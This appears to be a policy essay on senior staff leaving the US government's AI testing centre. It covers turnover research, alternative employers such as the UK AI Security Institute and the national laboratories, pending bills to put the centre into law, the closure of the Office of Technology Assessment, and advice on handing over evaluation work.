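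A new administration raised annual turnover among career senior executives by 20%, from about 8% to 9.6%, according to an NBER summary (2017). Turnover among supervisors rose by 0.2 percentage points. Across the government, about 100 more senior executives and 528 more supervisors left each year as a result. The effect was larger where an agency's outlook clashed with the president's. Bolton and colleagues estimated that political factors raised senior turnover by 30.9% in some agencies during an administration's first three years, which would take an 8% rate to about 10.5%.

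Most senior officials stay, even in agencies the new president dislikes, and talk of an exodus after a normal election is exaggerated. The losses still matter because they are concentrated at the top. Lewis told Government Executive that new administrations are most sceptical of senior executives and may sideline them, and that these executives also have the best outside offers (*Who Is Most Likely to Leave Government During the First Year*, 2017). Officials a grade or two below leave at a lower rate, and some stay because they hope for promotion. Lewis did not think these openings for promotion made up for the disruption (Vanderbilt University, *‘Liberal’ government agencies will lose more managers in the age of Trump*, 2017). In a small testing unit, the next in line may be a good evaluator who has never negotiated with a developer.

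*Executive Control and Turnover in the Senior Executive Service* (2019), by Kathleen Doherty, David Lewis and Scott Limbocker, treats departures partly as a result of political leaders' efforts to control agencies. A leader who cannot easily dismiss a senior executive can still make the job unattractive. Mark Richardson's *Politicization and Expertise* (2019) adds that an agency can lose skill even if nobody resigns. Learning a difficult subject takes years, and an official who cares about policy has less reason to do it if political appointees will make the decisions without her. This loss does not show up in a count of resignations, because an AI evaluator who stops learning new test methods is still on staff, although her knowledge may be out of date within a year.

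The turnover figures end in 2011, so they are a poor guide to the mass resignations and dismissals of 2025. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) mentions departures from the AI testing centre but gives no number. The centre has also lost two directors, a heavy loss for a small unit that depends on developers' goodwill.

### Where evaluators can go

The main destinations compare roughly as follows, although particular jobs vary a good deal.

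| Destination | Access to models | Independence | Pay | Chance of returning to US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Good, through agreements with developers | Free of the US administration, but answers to British ministers | Below the companies | Uncertain, since foreign government work may complicate a clearance |
| Congress | Little directly, though committees can demand documents | Free of the president, but dependent on a committee chair | Modest | Good if the administration changes |
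| State governments | Whatever state law makes developers disclose | Free of Washington, unless Congress overrides the state's law | Modest | Fair |
| National laboratories and federally funded research centres | Depends on the project, and can include classified work | Limited, because federal agencies pay for the work | Often better than the civil service | Good, since staff can often stay cleared |
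| Non-profit evaluators | As much as developers allow | Free of ministers, but dependent on donors and developers | Varies | Fair |
| AI companies | Best, but only to their own models | Least | Highest | Doubtful under the present administration |

The British institute is the closest match for an American evaluator's existing work. It has roughly $80 million a year, according to Associated Press figures. It has already tested models jointly with the American centre, so its staff know many of the same methods. An American would need permission to work in Britain and would have to pass British vetting, and she could not bring American secrets with her. British ministers could also lose interest in safety.

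National laboratories are a better choice for officials who want to keep doing classified tests. Contractors run most of them, so their scientists are generally not federal employees whom the president could move into Schedule Policy/Career. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which four senators introduced that February, would give the laboratories more of this work. It would have NIST and the Energy Department set up a joint testing programme, using classified facilities at the laboratories where necessary. But a hostile administration could still cut a laboratory's AI budget.

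Congress should have more use for evaluators from January, when committees under new chairs begin the investigations they have promised, but who would employ them is less clear. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the expected House speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction. If they succeed, the work will probably go to several committees, each with room for one or two specialists.

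States may act sooner. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and California, New York and Illinois already have safety laws for the most powerful models. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a draft federal package that would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. An evaluator who joined a state agency to enforce such a law could be unable to do so during that time.

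Non-profit evaluators can publish more freely than officials, but AI companies can limit their access or stop using them. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside testers also lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reports. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft federal package would have private auditors, licensed by the government's testing centre, inspect the largest developers, with a penalty of $1 million per violation. Developers could not then simply send the auditors away, but the centre would need experienced staff of its own to judge which auditors were competent.

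A company job offers the most money and the closest view of new models, but it can make returning to government difficult. The White House, for example, reportedly objected to Collin Burns as the centre's director because he had worked for Anthropic. Another administration might value the same experience.

Some officials who leave will prefer policy work. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, suggests drafting regulations now so that they are ready when an incident revives interest. She also recommends finding measures that help with other goals, such as preparing for cyberattacks, provided that advocates are honest about their reasons. Former evaluators are well suited to this work because they know which rules a testing unit could apply.

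### Bills to put the centre into law

Congress could make the centre harder to close, and its members have been trying since 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) compares two bills they considered that year, neither of which passed before that Congress ended.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 June 2026, with co-sponsors including Valerie Foushee, a Democrat. The House science committee approved it unanimously a week later, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. By mid-September it had not reached the House floor. In November Obernolte still hoped to pass his AI package before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование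 ИИ* (2026) ("Republicans in the US try to lock in weak AI regulation"). If the bill has not passed by then, it will lapse and its supporters will have to start again.

They would then need votes from both parties to override a presidential veto. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, but an override takes 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts more bills on AI testing but calls their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

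The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which was before the committee in June, would address some of the centre's recent problems. In summer 2026 the centre had only a marginal part in decisions on Anthropic's models. Under the amendment, the White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy that it convened, and the director could send findings straight to the National Security Council. The Commerce secretary would also have to report staffing gaps to Congress each year, so committees would learn of staff losses directly rather than from the press. The centre could exchange staff with similar institutes in friendly countries, so an evaluator could work in London for a time without resigning.

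The director also "may" publish evaluations but would not have to, so the 2026 pause in public reports could happen again. Developers could still decline to take part, and they could veto publication of any information they had supplied. The secretary could appoint up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the vice president's, but the text gives them no special protection from dismissal. The law would expire after five years, so it would cover the next change of president, in January 2029, but not the one after it.

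Money is the biggest gap. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the centre's present allocation. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment until he had a better idea of the cost. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the earlier draft of his wider package had $300 million over three years. Even if the bill passes, Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending law. In late 2026 the government was running on a stopgap measure due to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

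### What happened to the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress has already closed an expert body without repealing the law that created it. It set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise members on science and technology. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and promised to cut spending on Congress itself. They withdrew the office's budget, about $22 million a year, and it closed in September 1995, though the 1972 law is still in effect.

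OTA's reports survived well. Before leaving, staff collected about 750 of them on discs, and Princeton University put them online. The staff scattered to universities, consultancies, the National Academies and other government offices. Many kept working on technology policy, but no longer as a team that a committee could ask for help.

Supporters tried repeatedly to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In 2018 the House rejected a small sum for it by 217 votes to 195. The next year the House approved $6 million, but the Senate did not agree. Some Republicans had distrusted OTA since it criticised Ronald Reagan's missile defence plans, and others remembered its studies as slow. Congress also had a partial substitute in the Government Accountability Office, its spending watchdog, which began assessing technologies as an experiment in 2002 and created a dedicated team in 2019. That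 year a review Congress had ordered from the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening existing bodies instead of reopening OTA.

The watchdog's team preserved much of OTA's purpose, but this dedicated replacement came 24 years after OTA closed. An AI testing unit would probably lose more in that time. OTA relied heavily on panels of outside experts, and another office could invite similar people. A testing unit also needs developers' cooperation and methods that keep up with new models, which a successor could not get from an archive of old reports.

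### Handing over the work

An evaluator who might leave should start her handover long before she resigns. She has to leave the unit's records in place, and if she discusses official business on a personal account, she must copy the messages to an official one within 20 days. Classified notes have to stay on approved systems. Within those rules she can do a good deal:

- She can ask a colleague to run her test from the written instructions while she watches without helping. Whatever the colleague gets wrong is missing from the instructions.
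- She can keep a log of failed tests, including her own mistakes, in the unit's files.
- She can introduce a second person to each developer, so that the relationship does not depend on her.
- She can give her manager a contact address and offer to answer lawful questions after she has gone.

Officials who stay have to keep this material usable. A test that hasn't been run for a year may not work on new models, so they should run the important ones regularly even if their superiors no longer care about the results. They should also keep a list of former colleagues who would consider coming back, and help newcomers apply for clearances early. If their superiors forbid a particular test, they can still record that it exists and where the files are.

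Some officials can leave temporarily. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can lend a permanent employee to a state, a university, a federally funded research centre or an approved non-profit for up to two years, and extend the loan for two more. She keeps her federal job, but must promise to return for as long as she was away. The agency must agree, and staff on fixed-term contracts generally don't qualify. For a permanent official with a cooperative manager, this may be the best way to wait out a hostile director.

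### When an outside refuge makes neglect easier

One argument against giving departing experts very good positions elsewhere is that their work there could reduce the pressure on government to keep its own experts. If non-profit evaluators and the British institute could together test every important American model, a hostile administration could close its own centre without much visible effect. Reports would still appear, journalists would have little to write about, and legislators could spend the money elsewhere. The parents in Hirschman's example similarly reduced the pressure on the declining state school when they moved their children to better ones. The OTA case gives this argument some support, since the watchdog's work gave Congress a reason not to reopen the office.

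But the alternative is to leave experts with nowhere to go and hope the resulting damage forces the government to act. The public would suffer that damage first. If a model helped someone attack a hospital, patients would be harmed even if the attack persuaded ministers to act. Outside jobs also help the officials who stay, by making their threats to leave more believable.

The argument therefore gives outside bodies a reason to be careful about what they claim, but not to turn people away. Given Gottheimer's point about clearances, a non-profit evaluator can state in each report which tests it could not run, such as those that compare a model with classified attack methods, and whether any government had run them. Legislators could then see what they would lose by closing the centre.
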